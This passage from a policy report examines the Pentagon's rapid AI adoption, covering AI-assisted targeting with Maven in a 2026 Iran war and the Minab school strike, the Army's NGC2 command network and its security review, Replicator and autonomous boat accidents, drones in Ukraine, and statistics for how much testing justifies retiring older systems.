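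The helicopter squadrons are the closest example of early replacement by autonomous systems. The Army deactivated them about a year before the deadline for putting drones in every division. In July 2025 a Senate committee had asked which existing technologies could take over the squadrons' scouting. One candidate was a family of small drones launched from aircraft or from the ground. GAO's *Future Vertical Lift* describes these drones as still in development and includes reconnaissance among the missions the Army was considering for them. But each aviation brigade lost only one squadron and kept some of its attack helicopters, and the Army had begun to restructure its aviation in 2024, before Hegseth's order.

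The Army may reverse part of this decision. In May 2026 Hegseth told Congress he was taking another look at the helicopter cuts. Two days later a group of lawmakers asked him how the cuts would affect suppliers and production lines. If those suppliers and lines close, the Army could reactivate a squadron but have trouble finding aircraft for it.

Changes to human procedures are harder to track than the deactivation of a squadron, which the Army announces. A headquarters that stops checking a list by hand need not tell anyone. In October the Pentagon announced a pilot programme in which AI will help manage the classification of secret documents (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). In the 2026 Iran war, AI took over part of targeting, a more dangerous procedure. The loss of posts at DOT&E also removed human judgement, and no replacement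 has been named.

### Where the pressure comes from

Hegseth presents military AI as a race, with China as the main rival. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that China will subsidise its companies and steal technology while the Pentagon is still experimenting. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, adds that it may be too late to adapt once a major war begins, because the forces would have to redesign their units and training and find alternatives to Chinese drone parts. This is a good reason to start adopting AI early, but it justifies retiring an old system early only if the new one needs the same money or crews.

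Funding rules and deadlines both add to the pressure to adopt AI quickly. The Chief Digital and AI Office ranks projects by speed and impact, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Usage is easy to count, but staff may use a tool heavily because their commander tells them to. Impact is a better measure if someone compares the results with those of the old method. Hegseth ordered a funding review of exercises that do not meaningfully include AI, which makes such comparisons harder because troops would practise the old method in those exercises. Some of the deadlines also look unrealistic. Army headquarters are supposed to have AI-driven command systems by 2027, but GAO found that the Army had no detailed schedule for the new command network it hopes to field across the service by 2032.

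Money is less of a constraint than usual. Defense Daily's *Army’s ‘Invest To Divest’ Strategy For Transformation Plan* puts the cuts under the Army's "invest to divest" plan at $4.9 billion for fiscal year 2026, which would cover just over half of the $8.9 billion in new spending. But the Pentagon's whole budget grew by more than 13 per cent that year, to $1 trillion, according to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*. The Pentagon could therefore have afforded to keep more old equipment while testing the new.

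Vendors gain when the Pentagon buys faster. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes the targeting software Maven Smart System, has blamed regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China. Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, whose companies sell to the Pentagon, will help direct Project Meridian, a new study of future warfare. These men could be right, but their financial interest is a reason to want independent tests. The Pentagon also puts pressure on vendors. The AI company Anthropic insisted on limits to the use of its models in fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. Memorandum 11 now directs officials to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though officials may grant waivers.

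Career incentives probably also encourage fast adoption, although the evidence is indirect. The January strategy promises rewards for AI-first ideas and makes one leader answerable for each project's pace. The new command will have a four-star post, and the services are creating career paths for specialists in autonomy. An officer who reports that a tool is worse than the old procedure has no comparable reward. Steckler recommends ways of giving feedback that reward candour.

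Recent wars offer better evidence than the wargames behind Future Combat Systems, because troops have used the equipment against real enemies. Hegseth drew a fairly careful conclusion from Ukraine, that forces need a system that lets them adapt quickly and that no single type of drone wins wars. Steckler finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes in Iran but did not bring strategic success, and that drones still need a lot of help from pilots.

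### The case for speed

Officials argue that delay is dangerous. In remarks reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called barriers such as testing and security approvals "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Soldiers may die because a useful tool is still awaiting approval, and these deaths are harder to trace than deaths caused by a faulty tool. In November 2025, Hegseth said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

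The old rules did block useful software. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the policy, say many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. Approval to run a program on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and no Pentagon decision-maker in a mid-2026 survey reported getting it in under six. If approval takes 15 months and a company releases a new model every three, soldiers receive a model five versions old, while an enemy could be using the latest one.

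Whether delay leads to more deaths depends on whether the new tool is better than the old one. Suppose analysts examine 1,000 objects a month and misidentify 10 per cent of them. If a new model would halve that rate, waiting eight months for a test would result in 400 avoidable errors. If the model would instead raise the rate to 15 per cent, using it untested for eight months would add 400 errors. Only a test can show which case applies, but a one-month trial on 1,000 objects would easily be enough, and waiting for it would result in at most 50 avoidable errors. In this example, the officials who complain about slow tests have a much stronger case for shortening tests than for waiving them.

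### Testing that keeps up

Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security approvals and protect capability evaluations. For models that change often, they would make it normal to grant provisional security approvals, which establish whether a program endangers the network it runs on. A capability evaluation establishes whether the program does its job, under what conditions, and how it fails. They want independent testers to repeat this evaluation for each new version, comparing the model with human analysts and measuring how carefully operators check its answers when working at wartime speed.

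They also want the Pentagon to treat staff, computing power, data and evaluation as another pace-setting project with its own budget, and they want Congress to fund test centres at universities and federally funded research centres. They would give the project two years to show results, and they admit that the test methods barely exist. Officials who expect a new model every few months will not wait two years. A standing set of test cases could fit within the 30 days, but trials with ordinary troops would usually take longer, so the old procedure would have to stay available until those trials finish.

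Steckler agrees with much of the officials' case and wants the forces to accept more operational risk. But he thinks the Pentagon should modernise testing rather than eliminate it, because troops will not rely on systems they distrust. The long restriction on Patriot batteries after the friendly-fire deaths of 2003 partly supports this argument.

GAO also thinks the testing rules are out of date. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations, including bringing testers into programmes earlier and testing repeatedly during development. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven and partly with five. According to the letter from members of Congress, the Pentagon had carried out none of them by August 2026. The House Armed Services Committee has since proposed a national list of test facilities and a network of regional test centres in its draft of the next defence law.

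## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth told the forces to become "AI-first". American headquarters planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. According to The Decoder, the war was the first time the US military had used generative AI on a large scale in combat. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That day they also appear to have hit a girls' school in Minab.

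### From image to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, after its drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had been recording more video than its analysts could watch. The analysts also had to collect other information from separate systems, sometimes as printouts. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the project's first director, as saying that staff spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and the rest gathering it.

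The Maven Smart System brings the data, the target and the choice of weapon together on one screen.

| Step | What the software does | Type of software | What staff did before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Brings images, radar signals, communications and reports into one map | Data integration | Fetched each kind of data from a separate system |
| Detect | Draws a yellow box around a possible target in a picture or video | Image recognition | Watched the video and counted vehicles by eye |
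| Combine | Shows all the evidence about a place together and finds patterns in thousands of detections | Data integration, plus language models for the patterns | Compared the reports themselves |
| Propose and rank | Suggests targets, with coordinates and priorities | Reportedly includes language models | Drew up and ranked the lists |
| Match a weapon | Ranks available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike | Recommendation algorithm | Moved details between eight or nine systems |
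| Approve | Sends the order and shows images of the result | None, because a person decides | The same |

Image recognition, which is older than large language models, mainly sped up the work of analysts who search pictures. Engineers train a program on labelled pictures until it can mark, for example, a missile launcher in a new photograph. Large language models sped up the work of staff who read reports and draft options for a commander. These models learn from a huge range of text, so an officer can ask one in ordinary English which launchers have moved since Tuesday and what the enemy may be planning.

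Maven's language model at the start of the war was Anthropic's Claude, and accounts differ on how large a role it had in choosing targets. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the first day's roughly 1,000 targets. A former Maven official quoted by CSIS described a more modest role for language models, helping analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible responses.

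The Pentagon's AI chief stated under oath that Grok, xAI's model, had supported 2,000 strikes in 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. He made the statement to help block a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data centres, so he had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok.

### How fast the campaign went

On 8 April the White House reported more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Kane and Chaudhry give the same number as a count of strikes. Because one target can take several strikes, the figure is imprecise. It averages about 340 a day, consistent with the 300 to 500 targets a day that Al-Monitor (2026) reports for the period after the first three weeks.

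Kane and Chaudhry write that the opening tempo was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. These comparisons are hard to reconcile, because the first implies hundreds of targets a day in 2003, while the second implies that only 100 a day were possible before Maven. The tenfold figure may describe what the same number of staff could do.

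Maven's largest measured saving is in staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 cell that had handled urgent targets with more than 2,000. This compares exercises with a war, but the saving would be large even if the comparison overstated it several times over.

The software may no longer limit the pace of targeting. Kane and Chaudhry cite the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* for the claim that the programme can now handle 5,000 targets a day. The average day in Iran used about 7 per cent of that capacity. The supply of aircraft, weapons or worthwhile targets probably set the limit.

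All these figures measure speed and volume. The count goes up by one whether a missile hits a launcher or a school. It is also a poor measure of the strikes' effect on the war, since Iran was still able to mine the Strait of Hormuz during those 38 days.

### What is known about accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024. Military Times reported in March 2026 that Maven had identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since 2024, but no comparable figure for the 2026 version appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Maven has caught up with the analysts.

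Combat results from that period are no clearer. In February 2024 American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command said Maven had helped identify them. Iraq's government said the strikes had also hit civilian sites, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. That account does not establish whether the software, the analysts or the weapons were at fault.

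Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading language models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models have replaced the ones it tested, and its questions differ from the work in Maven, where a model can draw on reports the system supplies. The error rate in Maven could therefore be much lower, but the Pentagon has published no figure.

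The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, Al-Monitor reported in April. The White House claimed that all 13,000 targets were legitimate military targets. That is hard to accept after Minab, and the Arms Control Association notes that the New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of other civilian buildings. Critics blamed such errors on overreliance on AI. To support that, they would need to compare Maven's error rate with that of planners working without AI, and neither rate is public.

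Even a low error rate leads to many mistaken attacks at this volume. If 1 per cent of the 13,000 targets were wrong, American forces would have attacked 130 wrong places in 38 days. A slower campaign with the same error rate would have hit fewer in the same time.

### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School killed at least 175 people, most of them schoolgirls, according to *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). On 11 March the New York Times reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. An American official and a person familiar with the targeting gave similar information to the Washington Post, whose report was carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Two people told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data might be the cause. All these sources were anonymous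 and some may have spoken to more than one outlet, but the accounts agree on the main points.

According to later reporting, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps the military's databases of foreign sites, had given Central Command data that labelled the school as a military objective. When such data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against recent images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, writes that the officers apparently did not check the data sufficiently, and that press reports attributed this to the fast pace of the war's first phase.

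Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that public information showed a school at the site, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. An analyst had recorded that it was a school, but the military missed the note, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. In July, three people told CNN that the military had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

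The pace of the first day is therefore a weak excuse. A missile launcher may move while analysts look for a newer photograph, but a school is a fixed site, so staff could have compared the old and new images before the war began.

It is less certain whether AI contributed. The database already mislabeled the school as a military building, so the published accounts do not suggest that image recognition made the mistake. Former officials told Semafor that the people who had kept the outdated data that went into Maven were to blame, rather than the AI. If they are right, Maven passed on a human error without detecting it.

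The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* treats AI's part in the misidentification as an open question. It is not known whether Claude helped rank the site, or whether officers trusted the label more because it appeared on Maven's map, as automation bias would predict. Investigators were also examining the role of the NGA, which uses Maven. Commanders may also have skipped checks because software let them assemble a long target list so quickly. If so, AI would be partly responsible even if every program worked as intended.

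Crootof, a law professor, holds the Pentagon responsible and points to earlier mistakes. In Afghanistan, American strikes killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. These strikes show that the older procedures could also fail badly. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence in Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which would be an institutional fault whatever software the military used.

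Minab is also a reason to replace some old systems faster. The Los Angeles Times found flaws in the DIA's databases, and the agency was late in moving to a newer one. Some targeting experts think that automatically comparing entries with a public service such as Google Maps could flag suspicious ones for a person to review. A program that did only that would add a check without removing one, and it might well have caught this error.

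Some critics suspect that cuts to civilian protection played a part. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the Trump administration had tried to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon body that develops training and doctrine for reducing civilian deaths, but needed Congress to change the law first. A weaker centre could have made careless targeting more likely. But its job was to improve methods across the forces, and the public evidence does not link its troubles to the failure to check this site.

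The official investigation could settle much of this. It began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called on 13 July for the findings to be released. In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the November elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026).

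### Can people check targets at this speed?

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI in Washington on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from universities, think tanks and human rights groups, and none from the Pentagon.

The witnesses' main concern was that software can shape a decision while a person remains formally responsible for it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said AI in Ukraine had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes, and that the person deciding often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,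 critics warn*).

A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This only partly answers Mysyshyn, because the directive covers weapons, while much of the testimony concerned software that recommends targets to people. The directive also does not specify how much time or information a person needs for their judgment to be appropriate.

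David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, defends the military's approach. He told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls it. By that standard, Maven supports the chain, since a person orders each strike. Mysyshyn argues that if that person has too little time, the AI may in effect control the decision, even with no change to the software.

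The time available to check each target in Iran depended on the number of reviewers, which is not public. If 50 reviewers had each worked 12 hours on the first day, they could have spent 36 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets, enough to compare two satellite photographs. Ten reviewers would have had about seven minutes. Planners can also check fixed sites weeks in advance, which leaves more time for targets that move. The strike count alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the checks were too hasty. Maven is attractive because it saves staff, but if commanders cut as many staff as it allows, there would be less time to check each target.

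### What happened to the old procedure

Maven has mostly supplemented the old targeting procedure. DIA analysts still maintain the databases, intelligence officers are still supposed to recheck old entries, and a person still approves each strike. The software took over much of the work of collecting data, searching video and moving details between systems. The check that could have saved the school in Minab was part of the older procedure, and the military did not carry it out properly.

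Commanders could restore that check at once by refusing to strike any fixed site without a recent image, though this would slow targeting somewhat. Going back to targeting without Maven would be much harder. Twenty people cannot do by hand what 2,000 did in 2003, and analysts who rarely search raw video will lose practice at it, as Patriot's operators lost practice at identifying aircraft. CSIS estimates that Maven now has about 80,000 users. On 9 March, nine days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a permanent programme with its own place in the budget.

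After the dispute with Anthropic, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, so the Pentagon has already had to plan for losing one part of the system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that connecting other models to classified networks took a lot of work and that the department would never again depend on a single model. By 1 May it had authorised eight suppliers. Maven's image recognition and shared map do not need a language model, so staff who lost one could go back to the software of a few years ago without rebuilding the targeting cell of 2003.

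## The Army's new command network and autonomous drones in tests

The Army is replacing more with its new command network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), than the Pentagon did with Maven, because units hand in old equipment when the new equipment arrives. Like the failed radios of the 2000s, NGC2 is supposed to give soldiers in moving vehicles a shared picture of the battlefield, but this time the vehicles keep their armour.

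### Four layers

The Army divides NGC2 into four layers, each with its own programme manager. The descriptions and budget requests below come from GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026).

| Layer | What it supplies | Example | Request for fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Ways to move data between units | Satellite links, radios that relay each other's messages | $1,742 million |
| Infrastructure | Computers and storage that work with or without a cloud connection | A server in a commander's vehicle | $1,211 million |
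| Data | One common source of data for every program | A shared record of where each unit is | $140 million |
| Applications | The programs soldiers use | Maps, artillery and planning tools | $215 million |

Almost nine-tenths of the money was for the two lower layers, which are mostly hardware. AI tools run in the upper two. The Army article *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) reports that commanders used these tools in a May 2026 exercise to help recognise targets, predict supply needs and plan missions. A forward observer's handheld device sends a sighting to the division, software puts it on the artillery's map, and an officer sends the mission to the guns.

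The data layer is the main change from older command systems, which each handled one function, such as artillery or supply. NGC2 has more than 40 applications. Connecting each one directly to every other could take 780 links, while connecting each to a common data layer takes about 40. But a fault in the data layer can affect every application.

### A security warning

In 2025 the Army gave Anduril, Palmer Luckey's weapons and software company, a $100 million contract for the first prototype of its new command network. Anduril said it had a version working in a field test eight weeks later. On 5 September an Army technology official, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk", because an enemy could probably gain lasting, undetected access to it.

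BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, and that the system kept no record of what users did. One outside company's application had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code. Three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that the Army still had to assess.

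Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version, and Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, said the Army had worked with the developer to reduce the risks, according to Collins (2025). By the summer of 2026 the Army was scanning each application's code before admitting it and while it was in use. Monitoring tools had also automatically quarantined one application that behaved oddly, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

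These measures directly address the unvetted applications. The evidence that they work comes from the Army and its suppliers, and no follow-up as detailed as Chiulli's memo appears to be public. The memo also reflects well on the Army, because an Army official found the faults while the system was still an early prototype.

### From one artillery system to a division

The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado tested NGC2 in a series of exercises that began in the autumn of 2025. In one, crews using the new artillery software fired 26 live missions alongside crews using the older system. Anduril wrote that the old method suffered delays while the new one took seconds. Such direct comparisons with a legacy system are rare, but the seller reported this result.

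By February 2026 the division had gone from one networked artillery system to six and had practised against jammers, according to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026). The Army's test command found the transport layer resilient and effective in that exercise, but said the division had not tested it at full capacity. In May two brigades used all four layers while a "red team" attacked them with jamming and hacking.

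The hardest test was in July, when about 10,000 soldiers spent ten days in the Mojave Desert facing a live opposing force. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) draws on interviews with dozens of the soldiers. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the system "ready, but not done". Soldiers found the live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful, but hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data they needed. Some soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water, and others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets.

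Soldiers' approval of location tracking is weak evidence for the newer AI tools, because location tracking was also the most popular part of the network in Iraq in 2003. The Army does not appear to have published how often the AI tools were right or how often messages arrived. Even so, NGC2 has had a much more realistic trial than the Future Combat Systems network had before its cancellation.

### Handing in the old network

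NGC2 is meant to replace 13 separate command systems, according to MeriTalk (2025). AFCEA's *U.S. Army Poised for 30-Month NGC2 Sprint* reports that the Army first expected to need four to five years, but its chief of staff asked for the transport and infrastructure layers within 30 months. The complete system will take longer, and the Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps, the headquarters above divisions, by the end of fiscal year 2032.

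In September 2026, III Armored Corps in Texas became the first unit to replace its old network under this plan. Its soldiers are handing in what remains of WIN-T, the network that was meant to connect Future Combat Systems brigades to higher headquarters. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the corps is receiving only the transport and infrastructure layers for now.

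The exchange comes close to early replacement. It began less than two months after the desert exercise, in which some hardware had problems with the heat. Officials said they might drop the equipment that performed badly but did not name it, so it is unclear whether the corps received any of it. The Army also does not expect to finish its baseline lists of what each type of unit needs until about October 2027, a year after the exchange began.

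The risk is smaller than it would be with wholly new equipment. NGC2 shares some of its hardware with an earlier package, C2 Fix, which the Army had tested since 2024 and given to three divisions. WIN-T is more than 20 years old, and its users need something they can set up and move faster. In Ukraine, drones can attack a unit within minutes of detecting its radio signals. The Army could cheaply reduce the remaining risk by storing the old sets until the new ones have been used through a summer in Texas.

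A lack of money may slow the rest of the plan. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division cost more than $1 billion, so equipping 11 divisions at that price would cost more than $11 billion, not counting the corps headquarters or the cost of running the network. In October, the commander of I Corps, which is next to receive all four layers, said the pace depended on the resources the Army could provide (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

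### Short cycles instead of one large contract

In Future Combat Systems, Boeing managed the whole development, and the first large network test was due only after engineers finished the vehicle designs. For NGC2, the Army mostly buys commercial products from more than 60 companies. Soldiers try each version in the field, and the companies' engineers work beside them to fix it. If an application fails, the Army can drop it and keep the others.

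Competition is weaker in the data layer, where a failure would do the most damage. Lockheed Martin had built a rival version for the 25th Infantry Division, but in June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead development of a common one, and later awarded it a contract worth up to $1.8 billion for the work. By contrast, nine companies share $93.6 million for applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). The Army can easily replace a map program, but replacing the data layer would mean reconnecting everything that uses it.

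Short cycles also make it harder to decide when the system has passed its tests. Ellis told Axios, "It's never going to be done." Brigadier General Shane Taylor says in Breaking Defense's *Army wants to field all 11 divisions NGC2 capabilities in five-year window* that each division receiving NGC2 will also test new technology for the next one. Testers may therefore never see a fixed version, and a good result in Colorado may not apply to what soldiers in the Pacific receive a year later. In December 2025, Congress considered a remedy of withholding half of the programme's development money until it had proof that the system worked (The Washington Times (2025)).

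### Replicator's missed target

The Pentagon set a firmer target for drones in August 2023, when it announced Replicator, a programme of about $1 billion to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The systems were meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles, and to be cheap enough to lose. Officials said they would supplement expensive weapons rather than replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

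The Pentagon had delivered hundreds of drones by Replicator's deadline. T.S. Allen, who had run the first part of the programme until that summer, said thousands more were on contract (DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025)). The exact number delivered is classified, but if "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000 and the target of "thousands" meant at least 2,000, Replicator delivered less than half of its target on time.

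Responsible Statecraft summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation into the causes of Replicator's problems. Some systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to make in large numbers. The Pentagon had chosen some that were unfinished or existed only as a concept, which would put them near the bottom of the technology readiness scale. It also struggled to buy software that could command many different drones at once, and Replicator needed that software more than any single drone.

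The Pentagon moved Replicator to a new group under Special Operations Command in 2025, a year before it announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon had promised too much for the programme and missed its deadline, but the forces lost no existing capability because no service had given up older weapons for it.

### The boats off California

In July 2025 the Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic had built one of the two boats and BlackSea the other. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. Rescuers recovered the captain, who had been thrown into the sea.

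A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was making dozens of boats a month.

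The Navy has made progress since. BlackSea's type of boat took part in its first live-fire exercise in July 2026 (Barrett (2026), *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). In September the Navy ordered 30 larger unmanned vessels from three companies for around $40 million each (Ceder (2026), *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*), or about $1.2 billion in total. In October, Seck (2026) reported in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* that a medium-sized vessel was on its first deployment.

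### Why autonomy is harder away from the test range

A drone that works without a human operator has to recognise its target itself. Software trained on pictures of tanks in summer may miss a tank under a net in the snow, or mistake a tractor for one. Maven's accuracy in 2024 fell by half or more in bad conditions, but its users could check the result, which nobody can do for a drone that has lost its radio link.

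An autonomous drone also has to track its position. When jammers block satellite navigation, it must estimate its position from its speed and direction. A one-degree error in heading will put it about 175 metres off course after 10 kilometres and 1.7 kilometres off after 100. The drone can correct the error by comparing camera images of the ground with a stored map, but this is little use over open sea, which has no landmarks.

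Jammers can also break the link to the operator. A radio signal spreading through open air weakens with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre from it, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger when it reaches the drone. Changing frequencies and aiming the antenna both help. Autonomy also helps, because a drone that can finish its attack alone no longer needs the link, but without the link the operator can't stop it.

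Drones from different makers need much more than a shared radio frequency to work together. Suppose one boat reports its position once a second, but the software on another treats a boat as gone after half a second without a report. At 30 knots, the first boat travels about 15 metres between reports. The boats could collide even if both programs had passed their makers' tests.

### Drones in Ukraine

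Ukraine is the best evidence that cheap drones can transform a war. By one early estimate, it was using as many as 10,000 a month, and at that rate a thousand drones would have lasted about three days. Many were much smaller and cheaper than Replicator's. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, failed to reach their targets. Ukraine could accept that failure rate because the drones cost so little.

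Most of these drones were not very autonomous. A pilot usually chose the target and flew the drone most of the way. Some models could lock on to a target and cover the last few hundred metres alone if jamming cut the link. Both sides also used drones that trailed a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block, so the pilot could stay in control without radio.

The war at sea was similar. Reuters reported in 2025 that Ukraine's sea drones had effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet, though the drones cost about $250,000 each and are mainly remote-controlled. The US Navy wants swarms of boats that need no human command and cost up to a few million dollars each. Ukraine has kept extending its simpler design, and by July 2026 it was launching strike drones from its boats (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine is launching strike-drones from everything*). Russia has adapted too. In September,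 *The first USV duel* (Cazalet, 2026) described a fight between a Ukrainian and a Russian sea drone.

Ukraine also kept its artillery, mines and tanks. It expanded its drone force partly because it was short of shells, and it kept asking its allies for more. Drones often find targets for the guns, and ordinary shells still work in fog, high wind and heavy jamming, when many small drones cannot fly or lose contact with their pilots.

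## How much testing would justify retiring the older system

Ukraine kept its guns while it learned what drones could do. But a service that needs an old system's money or crews has to choose a date for retiring it, and so must decide how much evidence is enough. It can use statistics to calculate how many trials would show a given reliability. The reliability it should require depends on how well the old system works and how much harm a failure would do.

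### What a run of successes shows

Suppose a service wants a system that works on at least 90 per cent of missions. A system that works exactly 90 per cent of the time has an 81 per cent chance of succeeding twice in a row (0.9 × 0.9), but slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 29 times in a row. If a new system succeeds in all 29 trials, either it is more than 90 per cent reliable or the testers had luck that would occur in fewer than one in twenty such tests. They can then say they have shown 90 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence.

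In general, a system with reliability R passes n trials in a row with probability Rⁿ. The confidence C is one minus that probability, so C = 1 − Rⁿ. Solving for n gives the number of trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Engineers call this the success run theorem. Jose (2023) points out in *Deriving the Success Run Theorem* that it assumes independent samples. The table gives the number of consecutive successes testers need.

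| Reliability to show | At 90% confidence | At 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15 | 19 |
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

At 95 per cent confidence, the number of failure-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate the service will accept. This makes it very hard to rule out rare disasters by testing. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years to do this. Showing that Patriot misidentifies a friendly aircraft less than once in a million observations would take about three million observations without a mistake, more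 than its batteries made in the 2003 campaign.

Suppose an old system works 85 per cent of the time and its successor succeeds in 19 of 20 trials, or 95 per cent. The result is encouraging, but it does not establish that the successor is better. A system exactly as good as the old one would score 19 or 20 about 18 per cent of the time. Testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the successor's reliability is above about 78 per cent, because a system with 78 per cent reliability would do at least as well in about one in twenty such tests. With one failure, the successor would need 29 successes in 30 trials to show, with the same confidence, that its reliability is above 85 per cent.

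Even this assumes the 85 per cent is known. If the old system is a staff procedure with no such record, the testers would have to run trials of it too.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A system that works 95 per cent of the time has only a 23 per cent chance of passing 29 trials in a row. Testers could instead run 46 trials and allow one failure. Passing would show the same 90 per cent reliability, and that system's chance of passing would rise to 32 per cent. Larger tests of this kind reject fewer good systems, but they cost more.

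### Why AI strains the formula

The formula assumes that the trials resemble actual use, that each result is independent of the others, and that the system does not change after testing. These assumptions are harder to defend for AI than for a gun.

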